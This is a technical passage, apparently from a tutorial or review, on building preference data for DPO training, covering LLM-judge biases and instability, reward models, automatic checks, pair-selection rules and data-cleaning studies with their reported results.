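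The cost of comparing every pair grows quickly, since running each pair in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ calls for $n$ responses.

| Method | Calls for 4 responses | Calls for 7 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One ordered list | 1 | 1 |
| All responses together, one call per aspect | 4 | 4 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 12 | 42 |
| Each response alone, one call per aspect | 16 | 28 |

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three then tie on number of wins.

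Comparing each pair in both orders guards against position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Cui and colleagues found a strong position bias in SteamSHP, a small model trained to compare two responses. On one set of human comparisons, it was right 72.0% of the time when the better response came first and 38.8% when it came second, so it picked the first response about two times in three. The usual remedy is to average the scores from both orders. If the judge gives verdicts instead of scores, a builder can keep only the pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. For lists, a builder can shuffle the responses before each call.

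### Ranking the same responses five times

Shuffling prevents a systematic advantage for one position, but a single ranking may still depend on the order the judge saw. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether repeated rankings could identify the reliable labels. He took real chatbot prompts in 62 languages and collected responses from seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Qwen 1.5. GPT-4 then ranked the seven responses to each prompt five times at temperature zero. The five runs differed only in the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them.

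The rankings varied a great deal. Of the responses that came top, only 8.4% did so all five times, and of those that came bottom, 20.2% did. To measure agreement on each prompt, Devine used Kendall's $W$. For $m$ rankings of $n$ responses without ties it is

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of response $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every response has the same rank sum. Suppose a judge ranks the original three bread answers A, B, C twice and B, A, C once. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, and $W = 12 \times 14 / (9 \times 24) = 0.78$.

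To merge the five rankings into one, Devine used a Borda count. With seven responses, the best gets seven points in each ranking and the worst gets one. The response with the most points became the chosen one and the response with the fewest became the rejected one. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, on subsets of the 2,714 prompts:

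| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench, 6 languages | Belebele, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9 |
| Random half | about 1,350 | 7.47 | not reported |

The most consistent half gave a better chat score than the full set and a much better one than a random half. Always choosing GPT-4's response, which had the highest average Borda count, and rejecting GPT-3.5's, which had the lowest, gave a chat score of only 7.57.

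These results favour repeated ranking, but not decisively. Each row is a single training run, and the scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, rise and fall with no clear trend as the data shrink, which suggests considerable noise from run to run. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the MT-Bench answers, so the gain may partly reflect the kinds of answers GPT-4 tends to rate highly.

The filter also changed the mix of languages. The most consistent quarter included 39 of 86 Vietnamese prompts but only 16 of 97 English ones. A likely reason is that weaker models fail more visibly in Vietnamese, which makes their responses easier to rank. Devine expects rankings to be less consistent when responses are of similar quality. If so, the filter selects pairs with a wide quality gap as well as pairs with reliable labels, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

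### How stable current judges are

Newer judges still give different verdicts when a comparison is repeated, some far more often than others. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the test unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, sometimes only between a win and a tie. Most of these changes cancel out in a leaderboard score, but they remain in a preference dataset, where every verdict becomes a label.

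The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the outcome. When the judge in the same experiment was asked for a verdict without reasoning and several other instructions were dropped, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than in the unchanged repeats. A builder should therefore settle on the judge's prompt before ranking begins, since changing it midway would mix rankings made under two standards.

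*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges from the Gemini and Claude families, also at temperature zero. Between runs, 0.13% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 5–10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's varied. The share rose to about 40% on close calls. A consistent preference for one position did not explain the variation.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts when a question was repeated, random characters were added to the prompt or the order of two arguments was reversed. None of these changes should matter, but on average they altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The team deliberately chose borderline cases, and the models judged things like whether a text is toxic or machine-written rather than comparing responses. When someone disputed the verdicts, 25–71% changed, but this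 does not apply to a pipeline that asks for a single verdict and never disputes it.

The Meta team also looked for a way to identify fragile verdicts in advance without much computation. The size of the majority among the nine judges correlated with how often an item's verdict changed under pressure, with an average magnitude of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for one judge's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when the order changed. For a builder limited to three calls per comparison, this favours asking three different models once each over asking one model three times. However, a stable verdict can still be wrong, because judges that share a bias will agree on the same mistakes.

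### Length

Judges may share biases such as length bias, a tendency to favour longer responses. Length bias is hard to remove because longer answers are often better. The prompt in *MallowsPO* tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail, but also to ignore length. In one UltraFeedback example, about when to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave a two-sentence answer from Falcon 40B a 3 for instruction following and its own longer answer a 4. Its feedback on both answers was to add more detail.

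Shuffling the responses and ranking them repeatedly don't remove the bias toward longer responses, because a response's length is the same in every position and run. A builder can compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen ones are much longer, the builder can balance the data by dropping some of the pairs in which the longer response won or adding pairs in which the shorter one won. A student model trained on this data still needs a length-adjusted evaluation, such as AlpacaEval 2, because a judge with the same bias would score the student higher for learning to write more.

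### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour text from related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how this inflates evaluation scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers with SFT, then had the three models judge the students against each other. For a pair of students, their leakage score simplifies to

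$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right)$$

where $a$ is a student's win rate according to the judge that wrote its training data and $b$ is its win rate according to the other student's teacher. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the size of the effect depended on how closely the judge and the teacher were related:

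| Judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from pairing GPT-4o with Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1%. This is only limited evidence against bias, because the measure captures only differences between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama favored the same features, both could overrate both students and the score would still be near zero.

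In the most relevant test for preference data, the judge ranked responses instead of writing them. Li and colleagues used DPO to train students on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had ranked, and the leakage score was 5.2%. They attribute the lower score to the training method. But the judge also contributed much less, only a choice between two existing responses, and that may explain the difference just as well.

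Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect.

Telling a model judge to be fair does not reduce its bias towards responses from models trained on its own output. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 18.7 after paraphrasing the responses. Asking the judge to reason first reduced it to 15.6.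 Estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and correcting the scores for it worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

Where possible, it is simpler to use a judge unrelated to the candidate models, and a third model family for the final evaluation. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged a pool that contained GPT-4 and several models trained on its answers, and OpenAI's models received the highest average marks on every aspect. They were among the strongest models of 2023, so they may have deserved those marks, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much came from favouritism. Cui and colleagues also evaluated their trained model mainly with GPT-4, but they repeated part of that evaluation with Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured their model even more often.

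### Reward models

A reward model replaces the judge's written verdict with a number. Developers train it on existing comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it then scores each response in one pass, with no text to generate. That makes it cheap enough to rank many samples per prompt. Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM from Llama 2 13B on 749,702 comparisons, 340,025 of them from UltraFeedback. For pairs with scores, their loss also required a larger difference in reward when the annotated gap was wider:

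$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the two annotated scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

UltraRM agreed with human choices an average of 71.0% of the time across four datasets. When UltraRM picked the best of several samples from a 13-billion-parameter chat model, that model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 76.5% with one sample to 84.6% with two and 91.5% with sixteen. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and had also supplied many of UltraRM's training labels, so the gains partly measure how well UltraRM had learned GPT-4's preferences.

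A reward model also inherits the errors and gaps in its training data, and a high benchmark score does not guarantee good labels. Melikidze and colleagues compared their judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, the leading model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a scorer identifies the better responses. Skywork scored 0.839 and their judge scored 0.744, but in early experiments, student models trained on Skywork's labels did significantly worse than those trained on the judge's. The researchers do not explain why, so anyone building preference data should test a ranking method by training a small student model on its labels.

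Reward models can also check labels from another annotator. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that a reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. Removing the pairs on which it disagreed improved Llama and Qwen students on almost all benchmarks. In the Llama tests, the overall average rose by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points for each of five datasets. A reward model can also provide consistent labels for responses from different sources. When Sun and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's responses with the student's own, they relabelled both with PairRM, a model trained to compare two responses, so that a change of annotator could not explain a difference between the students.

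### Known answers and tests

For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. For code, it can run unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the right output for a given input. Both methods are usually cheaper than using a judge, and a response's style, length and origin don't affect the result.

Judges are also more likely to go wrong on reasoning prompts. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 recorded fewer ties and more losses for their model on these prompts than human annotators did. An expert then worked out the correct answers and counted a win only when one response was right and the other wrong. This gave 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, which was close to the human verdicts. Qwen3 235B has a similar weakness. On RewardBench 2 it scored 0.93 for safety but 0.69 for mathematics and 0.37 for precise instructions, many of which a program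 can check.

The main limitation is that a check says only pass or fail. Two correct solutions tie even if one is much clearer, and a prompt yields a pair only if some responses pass and others fail. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the student solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that four samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 88% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.9$ and 4% at $p = 0.99$. As the student improves, most of its samples on easy problems can't be used to form pairs, so the builder needs harder problems or more samples.

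Checks also make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". Faulty code can pass tests that cover too few cases, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Running known good and known bad solutions through the checker first will reveal its most common failures. A builder can also use the check to separate right from wrong responses and a judge to rank those that pass.

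### Choosing which responses to judge

Where no check exists, a builder can save money by judging fewer responses. Melikidze and colleagues judged only two of the 30 responses to each prompt and used a model to choose which two. They put 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen reward model. The average of the 20 predictions is a response's estimated score $r$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, measures uncertainty. Each response has a plausible range from $r - \beta\sigma_r$ to $r + \beta\sigma_r$, and $\beta$ here sets the width of the range. After every 64 prompts, they trained the networks on the new labels.

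They proposed two ways to pick the pair. DeltaUCB takes the two responses with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one range to the bottom of the other. DRTS draws a random score for each response from within its range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. They compared both with simpler rules by training the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, and by training a separate reward model on the same pairs:

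| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain for the student | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback: best of four and a random other | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The student initially averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better student than 60,000 pairs from the random or UltraFeedback rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full data from methods without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain comparison worked worse than random selection for the student. It mostly selected small models whose quality was hard to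 predict. Two older methods designed to find the best response also did worse than random selection, because they tended to pair two strong responses.

DRTS raised the student's scores by 0.259 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.143 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by only about 0.05 each on mathematics and instruction following. The system began with a reward model that others had trained on many comparisons, so it relied on more data than its small number of new labels suggests. A fixed rule that pairs a large Qwen model with a small one, without any judging, gave the student a slightly larger overall gain than DRTS did (0.137), but produced a much worse reward model (0.100).

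How much money this saves depends on who judges the responses. For the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, writing 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and selecting pairs took 32. A rough calculation from those figures gives about 110 GPU-hours for active selection on 10,000 prompts, compared with 160 for UltraFeedback's rule on all 60,000. The saving would be far larger with human experts, who would have to read 20,000 responses instead of 240,000.

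## Choosing and filtering pairs from a ranked set

A ranked set usually contains more comparisons than a builder needs, and DPO trains on one pair at a time. Suppose five responses to a prompt have scores of 9, 8, 6, 6 and 3. The common pairing rules pick quite different pairs from them:

| Rule | Pairs | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 9 over 3 | 6 |
| Best against a random other | 9 over 8, 6, 6 or 3, with equal chances | 1, 3, 3 or 6 |
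| Best with worst, second-best with second-worst | 9 over 3, 8 over 6 | 6 and 2 |
| All pairs | All ten except the tie between the 6s | 1 to 6 |
| Minimum margin of 3 | 9 over 3, 8 over 3, 9 over each 6, each 6 over 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Moderate margin of 2 or 3 | 9 over each 6, 8 over each 6, each 6 over 3 | 2 or 3 |

The moderate-margin rule rejects the only pair that the best-against-worst rule accepts. It also accepts the pair that prefers a response scored 6 over one scored 3, even though the chosen response is mediocre. UltraFeedback pairs the best response with a random other. Here, that would pair the 9 with the 8 a quarter of the time, and another judge could easily reverse their order.

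Using all pairs adds information, but not in proportion to their number. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the net push on each response is its wins minus its losses. Here that is +4 for the 9, +2 for the 8, −1 for each 6 and −4 for the 3. Most of the push is on the best and worst responses, which best-against-worst already covers with a ninth of the pairs. This may partly explain why the Tülu 3 team gained nothing from using nearly every possible pair.

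*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the third rule in the table, which turns $K$ responses into $K/2$ pairs, rounded down, with a wide range of gaps. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained more effectively and stably with this rule than with random pairing. But the paper's loss includes a target for how strongly one response should win, so training on a near-tie separates the two responses only slightly. DPO has no such target and treats 8 over 6 the same as 9 over 3.

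Recent pipelines often combine several rules. For small models that transcribe documents, *DharmaOCR* (2026) formed all ten pairs from each set of five responses, 237,260 pairs in total, then dropped those in which both responses scored below 800 out of 1,000. It deliberately kept garbled text as a rejected response. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for models that read images as well as text. It requires a minimum margin, keeps the four pairs with the widest margins for each prompt, and uses no response more than twice. The last limit stops one very good or very bad response from dominating the data.

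### The sweet spot among one student's samples

Sampling more responses per prompt widens the quality gap between the best and worst ones, by improving the best and lowering the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether these extremes make good pairs. They used four student models: the lightly trained SFT version and the developer's instruct version of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. Each student answered UltraFeedback prompts, the public reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and the researchers trained each student on the resulting pairs with DPO.

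The table shows best-against-worst pairing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.75% on AlpacaEval 2. The values in the middle column are calculated assuming normally distributed scores.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 42.98% |
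| 400 | 5.9 | 42.01% |

Moving from two samples to five helps a great deal. Beyond 20, the builder pays for more samples and gets a worse model.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their scores. They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each student and trained 84 models. Pairing the +2 SD and −2 SD responses gave the best results in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18% when trained on these pairs, about three points more than when trained on the best and worst of five responses. It scored only 34.63% when trained on the +2 SD and +1 SD pairs.

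They repeated 11 of the pairings on the same student with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: +2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| −2 SD | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| −1 SD | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| +1 SD | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| +2 SD | 28.42% | – |

The size of the gap alone cannot explain these results. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 400 responses lie about 3 SDs above and below the mean. Choosing the best response over one at −2 SD therefore gives the same gap, about 5 SDs, as choosing one at +2 SD over the worst, yet the first pairing scored almost ten points higher. The lower score seems to come from using the worst response itself.

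Xiao and colleagues explain this differently. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and argue that a very wide gap saturates it, leaving little to learn. But the actual loss doesn't contain those scores, and the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) confirms that every pair starts with the same weight, however far apart the two responses are in quality. The signal can fade only once the student has learned to separate them. That probably happens sooner with extreme pairs, since best-against-worst reached the lowest training loss of the pairings Xiao's team tracked. The worst of 400 samples is also something the student writes only about once in 400 attempts, so learning to avoid it does little for the student's ordinary answers.

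Their remedy is to keep sampling for the chosen response only, taking the best of all $n$ samples as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for −2 SD, although on average it lies only 1.16 SDs below the mean. The difference seems to matter little, because −1 SD works nearly as well in the table. With this rule, all four students generally improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, performance rose similarly and then levelled off.

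The gain from all this sampling is uncertain, however. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23% when they ran DPO on the same student with the best and worst of five responses, but they also quote an earlier team's 48.2% for the same recipe. That difference is as large as the sweet spot's gain over best-against-worst. Variation of this kind is far too small to explain the drop to 28% for near-ties or the ten-point difference between the two 5-SD pairings.

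### AIR: one change at a time

Xiao and colleagues varied only the pairing, while *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the annotation, the prompts and the pairs one at a time, with the rest of the pipeline fixed. Seventeen open models, from Qwen2 1.5B to Qwen2 72B, answered prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, and Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers from 0 to 9. Each run trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, which was also one of the 17, on 30,000 pairs with one pass of DPO. Six benchmarks tested the results on chat, reasoning, mathematics and code.

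In AIR, He and colleagues trained the best student with the simplest annotation method. When the judge scored each response alone, with no guidelines and no explanation, the student averaged 43.45. When the judge saw two responses at once, the average was 41.47, and adding a checklist of questions written for each prompt lowered it to 40.33. Using the judge's most likely score gave a result 1.9 points higher than averaging five sampled scores and 1.4 points higher than weighting the scores by their probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues chose probability-weighted scores for their agreement with existing labels, whereas He and colleagues trained a student on each kind of score. Both teams also found that a Skywork reward model's labels produced a worse student than a general model's scores did, by 1.4 points in AIR.

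To choose prompts, they measured the variance of the scores of five models' answers to each one. Training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 produced a better student than training on higher-variance prompts, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two large models had rated as excellent, by an average of 2.2 points. The five scores in the opening example have a variance of 4.24, so this filter would discard the whole prompt. Multi-turn prompts improved scores only on the second turn of MT-Bench.

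He and colleagues then compared ways of forming pairs:

- Margin: pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by an average of 1.29 points, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42.
- Absolute quality: with the spread of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. On Arena-Hard the difference was 17.1.
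- Source: pairs with one response from the student and one from another model beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the student alone by 2.56.

When either response in a mixed pair could win, the student averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.37 when the student's response was always chosen and to 15.88 when it was always rejected, which is below the 16.87 it scored before any preference training. He et al. suspect that when the source determines the winner, a student can learn superficial marks of the source instead of quality. SPIN also rejects the student's response every time, and it worked for Zephyr, but Zephyr was a weaker student with much more to gain from copying the chosen answers.

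Finally, they added the best choices one by one, with 14,000 pairs in each run:

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.03 | |
| DPO on ordinary pairs, scored two responses at a time | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| Score each response alone | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Margin of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| High absolute scores | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| Student's responses mixed with others | 44.61 | +0.65 |
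| Prompts with low score variance | 45.68 | +1.07 |

Together, the careful choices added 5.31 points, slightly less than the gain from ordinary preference training. Most of the improvement came from model-judged benchmarks. Arena-Hard rose from 30.2 to 38.9, while a suite of mathematics, coding and reasoning tests rose from 56.81 to 58.38. The main findings held with Qwen2.5 72B as the annotator, and scoring each response alone also worked best with UltraFeedback prompts. These checks make the direction of the effects fairly believable, but the smaller gains could still be noise.

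The findings on variance and margin also overlap. If five scores have a variance of at most 1.5, the best and worst can differ by at most 3.87 points, or 3 if the scores are whole numbers. The five answers to a low-variance prompt therefore cannot form a wide-margin pair. Part of the benefit credited to low-variance prompts may come from excluding wide margins.

### A recipe from October 2026

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a current pipeline that keeps best-against-worst but surrounds it with filters. LLM-jp-4 is a pair of open Japanese-English models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for any token. The team used no reinforcement learning, so all the preference training came from DPO. They built a separate dataset for each model:

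1. Sample prompts at random from the SFT data, and add one new source of safety prompts.
2. Draw four responses per prompt from the SFT model at temperature 1.0.
3. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. For safety prompts, the scale is 1 to 5.
4. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. If several tie for lowest, use up to two of them, each in its own pair.
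5. Keep a helpfulness pair only if the top score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. For safety, the top score must be above 3 and the gap at least 1.
6. Drop the pair if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, measured in tokens.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. In the opening example, a pair with the response scored 9 as the preferred one and the response scored 3 as the rejected one would pass the score filters. But if the preferred response had 300 tokens and the rejected one had 180, their length ratio would be 1.67 and the pair would be removed.

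The length filter applies whether the longer or the shorter response won. It removes pairs in which length is the most obvious difference, including some in which the longer answer deserved to win. The remaining chosen responses may still be longer on average. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, all the pairs would pass and the student could still learn to write more. A builder should therefore also compare the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses after filtering.

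Usable pairs become scarce as the samples improve, as they do with automatic checks. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer. From one mathematics source, the 8B model yielded 5,000 pairs each at low and medium effort but only 874 at high, probably because more reasoning often makes all four samples correct.

Liu and colleagues do not compare this recipe with other pairing rules, so their use of it is evidence of current practice, not evidence that the rule is best. The worst of four samples, though, is far less extreme than the worst response in the runs where Xiao and colleagues saw scores decline.

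### Removing mislabelled pairs

Some pairs that pass every score threshold still have the wrong response marked as chosen. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs. They scored each final model's answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

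The best method used six public reward models as a committee. Each votes against a pair if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and the builder removes the pair if more than half vote against it. The figures are average rewards:

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority votes against: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
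| Majority votes against: flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six vote against: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing suspicious pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so swapping the labels doesn't help. Some flagged labels were also correct, and swapping made them wrong.

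A committee is also better than a single judge at removing pairs in which both responses are harmful. A single judge still has to prefer one response, and it will agree with the existing label about half the time. Six models are more likely to split their votes, and a split vote makes removal more likely.

The results vary too much to rely on any single number. The unanimous rule removes only the pairs that all six models vote against, which are a subset of the pairs the majority rule removes. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule nearly halved the reward, while the majority rule raised it by a third. It is hard to think of a property of the data that would cause this, and unstable training seems at least as likely. GPT-4o's comparisons look more favourable, with the majority rule winning or tying 65% to 77% of the time against no cleaning, but because ties count as successes, two equally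 good models would also score above 50%.

Cleaning UltraFeedback yields a small gain. The majority rule raised the average reward of Llama-3-8B by 0.14. Among four other student models, it slightly raised the reward of two and lowered that of the other two.

### Removing pairs that are too difficult

A correctly labelled pair can still be one that the student is unable to learn from. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by testing whether models trained on other pairs could rank a given pair correctly. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

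1. Split the preference data at random into two halves and train a copy of the SFT model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute the DPO loss of every pair under the copy that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Train the student on the half of the data with the lowest average loss, from easy to difficult.

A loss above 0.693 means the copy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The measure is fairly stable. Models of different families and sizes learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, and the average loss correlated at over 0.92 with the training step at which a model first ranked a pair reliably.

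Training on the selected pairs from the binarized version of UltraFeedback gave Mistral 7B a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. Adjusting for length shrinks the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, because the selected pairs favour longer responses. The ordinary DPO figures come from another team's paper, so part of the difference may be due to different training settings. In the researchers' own runs with four student models, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. That comparison is fairer, although they also used AlpacaEval prompts to decide how much data to keep.

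Excluding the difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the rest, since shuffling the easy pairs gave a similar result. The method takes a lot of compute because the six extra training runs add up to three full passes over the data. A 3-billion-parameter model can sort the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model with less compute, but the results are slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are too hard for the model to learn, not simply mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Yeh and Li found that flipping often fails on noisy data too. The stronger evidence comes from training models of different sizes. On a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If the discarded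 pairs were all errors, a larger model should gain little from training on them.

### Removing pairs that teach little

Influence functions measure a pair's value by estimating, roughly, how much a training step on it would lower the loss on a separate validation set. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that pairs with medium influence are the most valuable. Pairs with very low influence do not help the model tell chosen responses from rejected ones and may even mislead it. Training on pairs with very high influence widens the margins of a few pairs while shrinking those of many others, which is a sign of overfitting.

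The remedy is to drop the pairs at both ends of the distribution. A pair's influence depends on the student model's current state, so a pair that one model should skip may be useful to another. Difficulty also depends on the student, but the votes of a committee of reward models do not, so a builder can reuse them for any student.

### Why the findings conflict

Sources disagree most visibly about wide score gaps. He and colleagues lost 5.42 points with margins of 4 or more, while Melikidze and colleagues did well with the best and worst of 30 responses, and LLM-jp-4 uses the widest gap among four. One difference is the quality of the chosen response. The best of 30 is nearly always good, but a margin of 4 on a ten-point scale also allows pairs where the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 1. He and colleagues controlled for margin when testing absolute quality, but do not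 report controlling for absolute quality when testing margins. When they combined the rules, restricting the margin added 0.45 points and requiring high scores added 1.36.

The units differ as well. Xiao and colleagues found that a gap of 4 SDs worked best, but all their responses came from one student. If that student's scores have an SD of 0.7 points on a judge's ten-point scale, 4 SDs is 2.8 points, which is within the moderate range in AIR. Scores spread further in AIR's pool of 17 models. The smallest Phi-3 model averaged 3.59 while most of the others averaged between 6 and 7, so many of the widest gaps probably involve an answer that failed outright. On this reading, the two studies' results largely agree that a student learns little from near-ties or from rejected responses far worse than anything it normally writes.

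The studies also disagree on whether to favour subtle or easy comparisons. Gao and colleagues remove the pairs that are hardest to rank, and Devine got his best chat score from the prompts that GPT-4 ranked most consistently, whereas He and colleagues favour prompts on which models score about the same. The age of the data and the strength of the student may both matter. Gao and colleagues used older UltraFeedback labels, which include many ties, and students with only light SFT, while He and colleagues used fresh scores and a student from a much stronger SFT recipe. The experiment with three sizes of Qwen suggests that a stronger student can learn from finer distinctions, but the labels must be good enough to capture them.

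The third conflict is harder to explain, because it involves similar filters on versions of the same dataset. One of the methods that Yeh and Li tested trains eight reward models on the preference data and removes the pairs with the smallest gap between chosen and rejected rewards, including negative gaps. This is close to removing difficult pairs. Yet on UltraFeedback, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data lowered the average reward from 4.11 to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73, while Gao and colleagues removed half and improved their students a great deal. Three differences in the set-up could matter:

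- Gao and colleagues scored each pair with models that had not seen it. The eight reward models trained on the dataset they were cleaning, so they could have learned some of its errors.
- Yeh and Li also used the filtered data for SFT, so every removal cost the student some good examples to imitate. The students of Gao and colleagues had already finished SFT on other data.
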